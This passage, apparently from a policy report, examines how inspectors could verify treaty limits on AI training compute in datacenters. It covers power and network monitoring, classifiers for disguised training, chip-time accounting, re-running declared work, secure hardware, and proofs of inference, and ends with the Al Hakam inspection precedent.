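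Governments would have similar objections. The draft acknowledges that military and intelligence datacenters could exceed the limit while doing work unrelated to AI. It would cover sensitive sites but allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Inspections of these sites would still face the integration problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

An honest mistake could also look like cheating. MIRI distinguishes clusters that national authorities overlooked from those that a state deliberately concealed, but both would be missing from the register. A cluster's size would help to tell them apart. A ministry might not hear about 24 chips in a university basement, but a government would find it hard to miss the power supply and staff that 10,000 chips need. For small clusters, the verifier would need evidence of intent, such as false sales records or orders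 to hide equipment. A treaty could also let states correct minor omissions without penalty, although a cheating state could use the same provision whenever it was caught.

The most important limitation is that a declaration breach shows only that a state kept chips outside the inspection system. For a training breach, someone must have carried out a prohibited computation, which may have produced a dangerous model. The declaration breach would be the same if the chips had only ever served customers and no such model existed. The state could end the declaration breach by registering the cluster and admitting inspectors, but a model trained there beforehand could still exist as a file elsewhere.

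## Measuring power, network traffic and chip activity on site

Inspectors inside a datacenter could read the type and serial number of every chip, count the chips and follow the cables between them, so they would no longer have to estimate the datacenter's capacity from its cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could start counting chips in less than a year, because the work needs people and cameras rather than new technology. Cameras on the racks and joint monitoring of the entrances would show whether anyone added, removed or swapped chips after the count.

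A reliable count of the hall's AI chips would mostly settle whether the site could run prohibited training. If inspectors found cryptocurrency machines, or a few hundred AI chips instead of ten thousand, they might have little more to do. They would learn less from the wiring, because operators of lawful sites also install fast links throughout a hall.

To find out what the chips are computing, inspectors would have to take measurements while the chips run. Baker and colleagues describe using network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors, which record physical quantities such as power. AI chips also contain counters that track the chips' power, temperature and activity. All three can help detect training, because a training run repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication many thousands of times.

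### One iteration of training

Developers usually train a large model by giving each of many groups of chips a full copy of it. Scher and Thiergart take Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, as their example. For most of its main training stage, each copy occupied 128 H100s. One iteration of such a run has four steps:

1. Each group receives different text and runs its copy of the model forward to predict the next token.
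2. The group works backward through the model to calculate the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the error.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group adjusts its weights in the same way, and the next iteration begins with new text.

The third step produces the heavy traffic. There is one gradient for each weight, and each takes up two bytes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an iteration took about 6.2 seconds, so each group would have to send data at this average rate, and receive it just as fast:

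405 billion gradients × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

Power use follows the same cycle, because chips draw more power while they calculate than while they wait for gradients. No group can begin the next iteration until the slowest group has finished, so thousands of chips speed up and slow down together. Kimpson and colleagues simulated datacenter power during this cycle, assuming that calculation fills 55 to 80 percent of each iteration and that power drops by about 30 percent while chips exchange gradients. Their simulated cycle repeats about once a second. Llama's iterations were several times longer, outside the range they searched, so a verifier would have to look for slower cycles too.

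Synchronized swings are large enough to show up on a building's main power supply. Suppose that the power of each chip varies by 100 watts. If 10,000 chips vary together, the total varies by 1 megawatt. If they vary independently, most of the ups and downs cancel out, and the total typically varies by only about 10 kilowatts:

√10,000 × 100 watts = 10,000 watts

### How inference differs

A service that answers customers has no shared cycle of this kind, because requests arrive at different times and the software keeps adding new ones and removing finished ones. The chips process each prompt in a short burst of intense calculation, then generate the answer one token at a time, which uses less power. Total power therefore tends to follow demand, with irregular variation from second to second.

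Groups of chips running inference exchange very little data with each other. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B would take in at most 85 kilobytes of text a second. In training, the same group would receive about 1.5 million times as much. Traffic inside a group is heavy in both training and inference, so a verifier would need to measure the links between groups.

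### Attempts to recognize training

By 2020, researchers had identified programs on scientific supercomputers from their power use. But Kimpson notes in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) that those early studies assumed the operator was not hiding anything. Several 2026 studies also tested disguised training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings every second from nine of the counters built into Nvidia chips. They used the readings to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to distinguish training from everything else. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on them. It learned to detect every disguise it was trained on. The hardest test used disguises that were new to the classifier and designed with knowledge of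 how an earlier version of it worked.

These results depend on the operator's own software reporting the counter values accurately. It could report false values unless the chips had protections that Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would still need. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They found that the clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory and draws less power.

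Kimpson used a similar sensor but tested an idea from Scher and Thiergart that needs no examples of training. Inspectors with temporary access to the code record a chip's signals while it does approved work, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. The table compares these three studies with the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. Only the simulations cover the power supply of a whole datacenter.

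| Study | Data | Workloads | Main result | Result for the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | About 150 (the paper's totals range from 149 to 162) | 98.2% of classifications correct | Caught 43–87% of training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings, five seconds each, on one chip | 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% of ordinary recordings classified correctly | Caught 48–88% of training, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
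| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one chip | One small language model, plus non-AI work | Flagged at least 99.9% of training | The same |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | Training against inference, with smaller jobs running alongside | Caught at least 96% of training in five-minute windows | Caught as little as 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day |

Kimpson's result looks the best, but he did not test the disguise that worked best in the two earlier studies. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule also deserves some caution, because they added it to counter a disguise they had already seen.

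The monitor that Kimpson tested also depends on accurate recordings of approved work. When he made them in a single session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Some faulty recordings stopped it from detecting hidden training but caused no false alarms that would have revealed the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor on known training.

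None of the measurements came from a cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips and detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips working together. None of the four studies tested how well network traffic alone would reveal training. Baker and colleagues think a network tap could verify a whole workload, but they list both the device and the analysis of its data among the unsolved problems.

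### Why the signals are indirect

A power meter measures electricity rather than arithmetic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked whether it could at least limit how much hidden computation had taken place. They began with a simple relation:

energy used = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead

The verifier can measure only the energy used. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the kind of arithmetic, so the same reading could come from a small amount of energy-intensive computation or a large amount of computation that uses little energy per operation. In the worst case, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could have done in the declared number format. This is a cautious upper bound, but the researchers also constructed a case that actually hid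 41 percent. Re-running the declared work, along with other restrictions on the operator, lowered the bound to about 6 percent.

Regular swings in power are not proof of training either. Kimpson and colleagues point out that running a finished model over a large batch of test questions may produce a similar cycle. On a single A100, they also measured a slow oscillation caused by the chip's own power management. Their detector would also respond to permitted training, because the cycle does not show a run's size or how long it has been going.

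Operators also have ordinary reasons to weaken these signals. Large synchronized swings in power demand cause problems for the electricity grid, so a datacenter may smooth them with energy storage. A site can also mix its workloads. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modeled training jobs that used whatever chips customers' requests left free, and found that this evened out total power demand. Reinforcement learning and methods that synchronize less often also make training look more like inference.

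An operator who wanted to hide training could deliberately change the signals, though this would usually make training less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The one that worked best in the facility simulations required 93 percent more computation in a small experiment. Such inefficiency might discourage a company, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that even doubling the training time would stop a determined state.

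### Limiting the links between chips

A verifier could make large training runs impractical, rather than trying to recognize them, by slowing the network links they depend on. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a datacenter into pods of perhaps 128 chips. The chips in a pod would keep their fast links to one another, so the pod could serve a large model to customers. Special network equipment would limit all traffic in or out of the pod to about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check this equipment with visits and cameras, without seeing the operator's code.

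The proposed limit is slightly above the 85 kilobytes a second that a pod needs for inference, and about a million times too low for ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart also allowed for low-communication methods. From small experiments published in 2023 and 2024, they estimated that groups could exchange updates 100 times less often and make each update 100 times smaller:

131 gigabytes per second ÷ (100 × 100) = 13.1 megabytes per second

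That is still about 100 times the limit. A run that should take three months would take roughly 25 years.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge several drawbacks. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at the limited speed would take about 75 days, so operators would need occasional periods of fast access, perhaps every 48 hours. The limit could rule out services that produce images, audio or video. Inspectors would have to make sure the pods had no other means of communication. A state that decided to leave the treaty could restore the fast links quickly. Better training methods might close the gap between what training and inference need. If developers came to use most of their computation to generate training data, pods could do that work within the limit.

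A pod can also train a model by itself. At the speeds assumed for the example site, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven to eight months, 10^25 in about six years and 10^27 in about 600 years. Slow links between pods would therefore do much more to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP than to enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24.

### Arriving after the run has finished

Sensors record only what happens while they are in place. The example site, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, needs 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors arrived on day 40, the chips might be answering customers' questions, and a perfect classifier would identify the work as inference. If they arrived on day 20, they would find the training run in progress but could measure only the remaining nine days, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of the limit, so they would need other evidence of what the chips had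 done before.

Negotiating access can take far longer than a training run. The IAEA first visited al-Kibar nine and a half months after the air strike there. In that time, the example site could have completed ten runs of 10^25 FLOP, one after another, and inspectors who measured its power supply and network traffic afterward would have found no trace of them.

Sensors are most useful at declared facilities, where they can operate from the day the chips arrive. At a newly discovered site they can monitor future work, but evidence of earlier training would have to come from records, people or the model itself.

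### What an alarm justifies

An alarm from a classifier means that the signal resembles training, whereas an alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something unlike its declared work, which could be an undeclared weather simulation. The monitor even flagged a run that calculated updates and then discarded them all, so the model never changed.

False alarms would be common at a large site if inspectors judged each chip separately. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training, so it would wrongly flag about 300 chips in a lawful hall of 10,000. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 monitors would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

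Combining many readings reduces false alarms. The detector in the facility simulations wrongly flagged 1 percent of five-minute windows, or about three a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a test that accumulates evidence from successive windows. It raised a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

A detector may correctly identify training that is lawful. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 datacenters are carrying out prohibited runs, and that 294 of the other 980 are doing permitted training. A detector that catches 96 percent of training and wrongly flags 1 percent of sites that are not training would flag about 19 prohibited runs, 282 permitted ones and 7 sites that were not training anything. A flagged site would have only a 6 percent chance of carrying out a prohibited run. If all 980 lawful sites did only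 inference, that chance would be 66 percent. An alarm is therefore much more serious at a site that the state has declared to be for inference alone.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation. They could then review the code on the chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, to see whether the operator has broken the treaty or the monitor needs updating.

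## Accounting for chip time and re-running declared work

Sensors show what chips are doing while somebody is watching, but a limit on total FLOP applies to months of computation. The most direct way to prove or rule out a violation is to reconstruct what the chips computed. The operator has to keep records during the work, and the verifier has to check whether those records are accurate and complete.

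### Weight snapshots and random chip checks

The idea goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from 2022. His scheme relies on firmware, the basic software built into a chip, and has four steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. It also calculates a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint because any change to the weights would give a different code. The operator stores the copy, and the chip stores the hash.
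2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry of owners. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them.

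One chip holds only part of a large model, but that part still contains millions or billions of numbers, and their exact values depend on everything that happened earlier in the run. An operator would struggle to invent a different history that ended in the same numbers. The snapshots are taken at random times so that the operator cannot load weights from permitted work just beforehand.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a prohibited run. Shavit wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. With a stock of 100,000 H100s, that would take about 770 chip inspections a year. By the same formula, the example site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 75 a year, or about 760 if the limit were 10^24 FLOP. These figures assume a snapshot every ten days on average. They apply only to runs at least twice as large as the limit,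 because a snapshot from before the run crossed the limit would not show a violation.

Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide and estimated that 232 inspectors would be needed, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about 20 million advanced AI chips, so the number of inspectors would roughly double, but they would still make up a small organization by government standards.

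Shavit presented the scheme as a set of problems for others to solve, some of them serious. Many chips already on the market lack the security features it needs. He also knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish training from other programs. Until someone found one, operators would have to exempt some chips, and the inspections would show only that no prohibited run had used the remaining chips.

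### Checking the records and looking for omissions

Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared work from looking for undeclared work, and the two tasks call for different methods. A verifier can check declared work by re-running a sample of it to see whether it gives the recorded result. Looking for undeclared work requires compute accounting, which means comparing what a site's chips could have computed with the work that the verifier has confirmed.

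The two methods depend on each other. Re-running could confirm every record at a site and still miss a training run that the operator never recorded. The chip-time account could balance because the operator had filled the missing time with invented work. Neither method would find a second datacenter that the state had kept secret. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat would target the weakest part of the system, so the whole system is only about as strong as that part.

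### An account for the example site

At 40 percent of their peak speed, the example site's chips can perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. Suppose that the site is a declared facility and that the verifier has confirmed work equal to 92 percent of this amount. The rest is unexplained:

3.1 × 10^25 FLOP × (1 − 0.92) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is as much as 800 of the chips could do in the whole period, or all 10,000 in about a week.

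Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the unexplained compute is enough for a prohibited run. To rule one out, the verifier would have to account for about 97 percent of the site's capacity. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the unexplained compute is a quarter of what a prohibited run would need, so if the figures are right, no such run took place entirely at this site in those ninety days.

The verifier still has to keep track of the gap. If the site left 8 percent unexplained all year, the unexplained computation would reach 10^25 FLOP. Five such sites sharing one run would pass that figure in one ninety-day period.

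The estimate of capacity matters at least as much as the records. If the operator's engineers had run the chips at 50 percent of their peak speed instead of 40 percent, the site could have performed 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Subtracting the same verified work would then leave about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, just over the higher limit. Baker and colleagues report that this percentage, called utilization, ranges from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming.

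They describe three ways to draw up the account. The verifier could estimate the number of operations from power readings, but the energy that an operation takes varies widely. The verifier could compare each chip's physical signals with those expected from the declared work, and count only the hours that match. Or the verifier could count the hours that chips were active and calculate how many of them the declared work should have taken:

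chip-hours explained = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best realistic utilization)

Ten thousand chips running for ninety days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40 percent utilization, the verified work accounts for 19.9 million of those chip-hours. At 50 percent, the same work would have taken only 15.9 million, leaving 26 percent of the chip time unaccounted for.

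### What can cause a gap

A gap shows that the operator had an opportunity to do undeclared work, but honest operators will have gaps too, because chips break down, wait for data or stand idle between jobs. If the example site's chips did only declared work for the full ninety days but averaged 36.8 percent of their peak instead of 40, that alone would produce the whole 8 percent gap. The weather also affects throughput, which varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

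Some gaps come from the way engineers write software. Training programs often have a chip repeat a calculation because this can be faster than storing the result and fetching it later. The chip then performs more operations than the model requires. A verifier who estimated operations from power readings would count the repeats, but a calculation based on the size of the model and its data would omit them.

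If the verifier assumes a high utilization, a training run is harder to hide, but honest operators may be unable to explain their chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. That seems reasonable for a commercial datacenter, though a government may not want foreign engineers to tune its software.

If most lawful sites could not account for 5 to 10 percent of their chip time, a gap of 8 percent would hardly change the probability of a violation. The verifier would learn more from what the chips were doing during the unexplained hours. If power meters show that 800 chips sat idle, they were not training a model. If those chips were busy for three months and the operator has no record of any work on them, the operator needs to explain what they were running, although it might have been a classified simulation.

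An operator can also hide a gap in its accounts by exaggerating how much computing the declared work required. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit code full of calculations that it never carried out. Baker and colleagues would look for near-duplicate jobs and check the code for useless steps. They consider padded code one of the harder tricks to counter.

### How many records to check

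Re-running all the declared work would take as much computing as doing it in the first place, so the verifier has to take a sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the probability of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the probability that *k* randomly picked records are all true is (1 − *f*)^*k*. When 5 percent of the records are false, the probability that sixty checks include at least one false record is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent.

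The example site has 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP of declared work. The table shows what share of it the state would have to falsify to hide runs of different sizes, and how many checks would give the verifier a 95 percent chance of picking a false record.

| Size of the hidden run | Share of records that are false | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.35% | about 860 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.5% | 85 |
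| 10^25 FLOP | 35% | 7 |

A few checks are enough when the limit is high, because a run that large would take up much of the site's chip time. A state could reduce its risk of being caught by combining methods. It might fit 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of a prohibited run into the unexplained gap and falsify records for the other 7.5 × 10^24. The verifier would then need ten checks instead of seven. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for such combinations, for example by setting the threshold for each kind of cheating at half the overall limit.

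The formula assumes records of equal size. If their sizes vary, the state could hide the run behind a few very large records, so the verifier should choose records with probability proportional to the computation they represent. The choices must also be random and independent, and the state must not be able to predict them or rewrite a record after learning that it was chosen. Having the state hand over a hash of every record beforehand would prevent rewriting.

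The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detected only half of the false records examined, sixty checks would catch the state about 78 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

Sixty checks have a 95 percent chance of catching a state that has falsified one record in twenty. The probability that a state is honest after passing all sixty is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely the state was to cheat in the first place. Finding a false record does not prove prohibited training either, since the operator may have been hiding a smuggled customer list or a mistake instead.

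Re-running sixty records need not take much computation. If the operator divided ninety days of work into 10,000 equal records, sixty of them would contain 0.6 percent of the computation, and 100 H100s could repeat that share in about 50 days. With 100,000 records, re-running sixty would take the same chips five days.

### Re-running a piece of training

To check a training record, the verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the weights the operator saved. For inference, the verifier runs the recorded model on a sample of prompts. Many scientific simulations also save their state at intervals, so the verifier can re-run part of one in much the same way. Shavit proposed doing this on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides have secured.

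Even an accurate record of declared work will not match a re-run exactly. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Large chips do many additions at once in an order that can vary from run to run, and in training each small difference carries over into the next step.

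The verifier can therefore ask only that the two sets of weights be close:

distance between recorded weights and re-run weights < tolerance

The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest operators to pass but tight enough to leave a cheat little room to alter the record. Baker and colleagues describe ways to remove the differences between honest runs for inference. The operator can record the random numbers it used, keep the same prompts in the same batch, and calculate with whole numbers, which a chip can add without rounding. Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, which can repeat its work exactly. In some training experiments, the differences between honest runs were small compared with the signs of cheating.

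Deliberate forgery is a harder problem. Re-running began as a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a particular model, and other researchers soon found ways to fool the original test. A state has advantages over an outside forger because it knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use extra computing power to disguise it.

One trick is to join pieces of different runs and present them as a single run. Almost every piece would pass when re-run, and a random sample would probably miss the few places where the pieces join. The verifier would need a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every piece. Another trick is to write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data instead of calculating them. The result would match perfectly when the verifier ran the same code.

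Baker and colleagues list many possible defenses. The treaty could require the operator to start from random weights and use the data in a random order, and the verifier could confirm both. Requiring random starting weights would also prevent the operator from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. The verifier could also test each checkpoint for memorization of the data used just before it, which a real checkpoint should show. These defenses have had only limited testing, and nobody has proved that they would stop an attack that researchers haven't thought of.

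One of the best checks on declared training requires the operator to fix the order of the training data in advance. Reinforcement learning weakens this check because the operator cannot fix the order of data that the model has yet to generate. A re-running scheme that worked only for ordinary training on existing text would leave out a lot of AI training.

### Recording traffic outside the chips

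The records described so far come from the operator. A network tap would let the verifier make its own record of the data that passes between machines. To avoid giving the verifier the data itself, the tap can record only hashes, while the operator stores the traffic. Later the verifier picks some traffic at random, and the operator has to produce it and show what computation it came from.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper MIRI published in June, proposes a system of this general kind that operators could quickly add to existing datacenters. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how two rivals could use such a system without agreeing on whose chips to trust. They would repeat the same computation on separate equipment and compare the results. The only hardware both sides would have to trust is some simple analog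 parts that both can inspect.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes checking what leaves the chips rather than what they compute. All traffic passes through a checkpoint that the verifier controls. The operator then has to show that a randomly chosen output is what a permitted computation would have produced from the recorded inputs. The better the permitted computation predicts the output, the less other information the operator could have hidden in it.

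This approach is appealing because a hidden training run is of little use if its results cannot leave the datacenter. If unexplained traffic were limited to 1 kilobyte a second, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 32 years to send out. The verifier would still have to rule out other routes, such as a hidden cable or a person with a storage drive.

### Secure hardware inside the chips

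Shavit's firmware would be useless if the operator could switch it off or replace it. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing keeps a program and its data encrypted while the program runs, and the chip signs a certificate identifying the program. With both, a chip could certify its own work, so the verifier would not have to infer anything from power readings.

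Many chips already have some version of these features. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features would withstand a state that owned the chips and could take them apart in a laboratory. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high official rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products of this type in 2024. The verifier may also distrust the company that designed the chip, particularly under a treaty between the United States and China.

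Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but flaws in the hardware are permanent. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore see separate devices, such as network taps, as the better way to adapt existing datacenters. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for training or running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

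### FlashProve and cryptographic proofs

Inspectors could rely on a cryptographic proof instead of trusting the chip. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the company running the model first commits to a fixed set of weights, so it can't substitute others later. For each answer, the software then produces a proof that the answer came from that model. A customer or inspector can check the proof without seeing the weights.

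*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

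Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A site that used 10,000 chips to serve customers would need at least 720,000 more to prove every answer as it went along. But a verifier could ask for proofs of only a sample, provided that the operator had to commit to its records before learning which requests the verifier would choose. Proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the site's GPU time.

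At least one other system besides FlashProve has reached a usable speed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives early results from the company Attestable, which proved 53 to 77 tokens a second on one H100 with the smaller model Gemma 4 31B. Checking took well under a second.

These proofs could stop a state from inventing customer work, but not from training a model as well. An operator could serve customers with a tenth of its chips, prove every answer, and use the rest for a prohibited run. The proofs also don't establish which chips produced an answer, so the operator could even do the customer work in another building. The verifier would still have to add up the proved work and compare it with how much the site could have done.

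There are also doubts about the software. The team proved that the protocol is sound using Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could become part of a toolkit for verifying rules on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the phrase "intermediate progress", which fairly describes the work so far.

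### What was ready in late 2026

Estimates of when these tools will be ready vary. In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount of computing power, and how it is split between training and inference, among the things a verifier could check immediately or in the near future. A month later, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimated that verifying AI work in datacenters might be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. This would require special hardware in the datacenters and a separate datacenter that both sides had checked.

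Later accounts support the more cautious of these views. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary concluded that many approaches were not yet ready for use at scale, and it left evidence about training, as opposed to inference, to future research. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 1, 2026), David (in Somerville) also judged that the technical tools were not ready. He says he is not an expert, but his conclusion agrees with the state of the individual tools.

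| Tool | Stage in late 2026 | Main obstacle to use under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras and power meters | Available equipment | Access to the site |
| Confidential computing | Commercial product | Physical attacks by the state that owns the chips |
| Network taps with re-running of inference | Pilot on a rack of servers | Use across a whole datacenter |
| Cryptographic proofs of inference | Working prototypes | Computing overhead, and no information about other work |
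| Re-running of training | Research | Forged records and reinforcement learning |
| Complete compute accounting | Research | Uncertain utilization |
| Shavit's weight snapshots | Proposal | Chips without the necessary firmware |

The pilot in the third row belongs to Amodo, a hardware engineering company. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system that runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s and combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing recorded answers with re-run ones despite small numerical differences. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring devices to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This makes the project some of the most useful work under way, since tests by people who want a tool to work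 rarely show how it would hold up against a state trying to defeat it.

Researchers also disagree about how to combine the tools. Much of the recent argument is about Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Its verification section includes ways to let datacenters run finished models but not train new ones. Operators would remove the fast network between racks, periodically erase the racks' memory, and let the verifier record traffic and re-run a sample.

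Critics point out that a matching result from re-running the work would not prove it was inference, because a second machine could also repeat a training run and get the same result. Supporters answer that the verifier would accept only programs and weights from an approved list. That solves the problem, but each new model would need approval before anyone could run it.

Erasing memory is meant to stop a rack from slowly accumulating the results of training. In an early engineering test, erasing one rack took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might shorten the erasure to less than an hour. Critics doubt that slower connections would be enough on their own, because some training methods need little communication.

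David (in Somerville) expects that if a treaty took effect before these tools were ready, a pause in training would mean shutting datacenters down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Confirming that a building has no power is easier than determining what 10,000 running chips are computing. Better tools would allow datacenters to reopen for permitted work, so they might mainly reduce what countries give up by joining a treaty.

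### A datacenter that nobody declared

Almost all of these methods need somebody to start keeping records before the work begins, which would not happen at a secret site. If inspectors discovered the example site after it had run for ninety days, the whole 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be unexplained, even if the site had only answered customers' questions.

Shavit's snapshots are a partial exception. If the chips had left the factory with his firmware, they would have stored hashes of model weights in the secret building too. Inspectors could not read the weights from a hash, but they could require the operator to produce the weights that matched it. Shavit argues that refusing to cooperate with verification, like refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, is itself an indication of guilt.

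Without such chips, the verifier would depend on whatever files the operator had kept for its own purposes. Developers normally save checkpoints so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. Inspectors who found a series of checkpoints, together with the data and code, could re-run parts of the training and estimate its total FLOP, but an operator who expected a visit could delete all the checkpoints within hours.

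## Testing a civilian explanation against records, people and the trained model

When an undeclared datacenter is discovered, its operator will have an explanation, and inspectors may have no trustworthy technical records to check it against. United Nations inspectors faced this problem in the 1990s at Al Hakam, a factory in Iraq that supposedly made animal feed. Al Hakam is a closer precedent than al-Kibar because its equipment, mainly fermenters, had a plausible civilian use. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), biological production equipment has no features that point unambiguously to weapons work.

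The UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNMOVIC replaced it in 1999.

### The animal-feed factory at Al Hakam

Iraq built Al Hakam in 1988 in the desert 60 kilometers southwest of Baghdad, without foreign contractors. Coalition aircraft did not bomb it in 1991, and no government later named it to the inspectors as a suspect site. The inspectors learned of it from Iraq, which declared it in May 1991 as a plant for vaccines or single-cell protein, a feed made from yeast or other microorganisms. Iraq later said the plant had only ever been for animal feed. The inspectors therefore knew the factory's location from the start, and only its purpose was in dispute.

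The inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991 and noticed air-defense units around the perimeter, bunkers, and a weak economic case for making feed there. But Iraq had already cleaned its production sites and removed the records, and samples from the equipment tested negative. The inspectors also assumed that the plant had too few barriers against escaping microbes for anyone to produce dangerous ones there. As late as 1994, an internal inspection report concluded that Iraq could not use Al Hakam to produce biological weapons, which infuriated some members of the team, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare. Iraq had in fact produced anthrax there. A verifier could make a similar mistake by assuming that a state would train models only on the hardware a commercial developer would choose.

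Purchasing records proved more useful than the building. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to match the equipment and growth medium (the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply) that Iraq had acquired with their uses. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) states that an Iraqi purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospital tests. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted them almost two centuries, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

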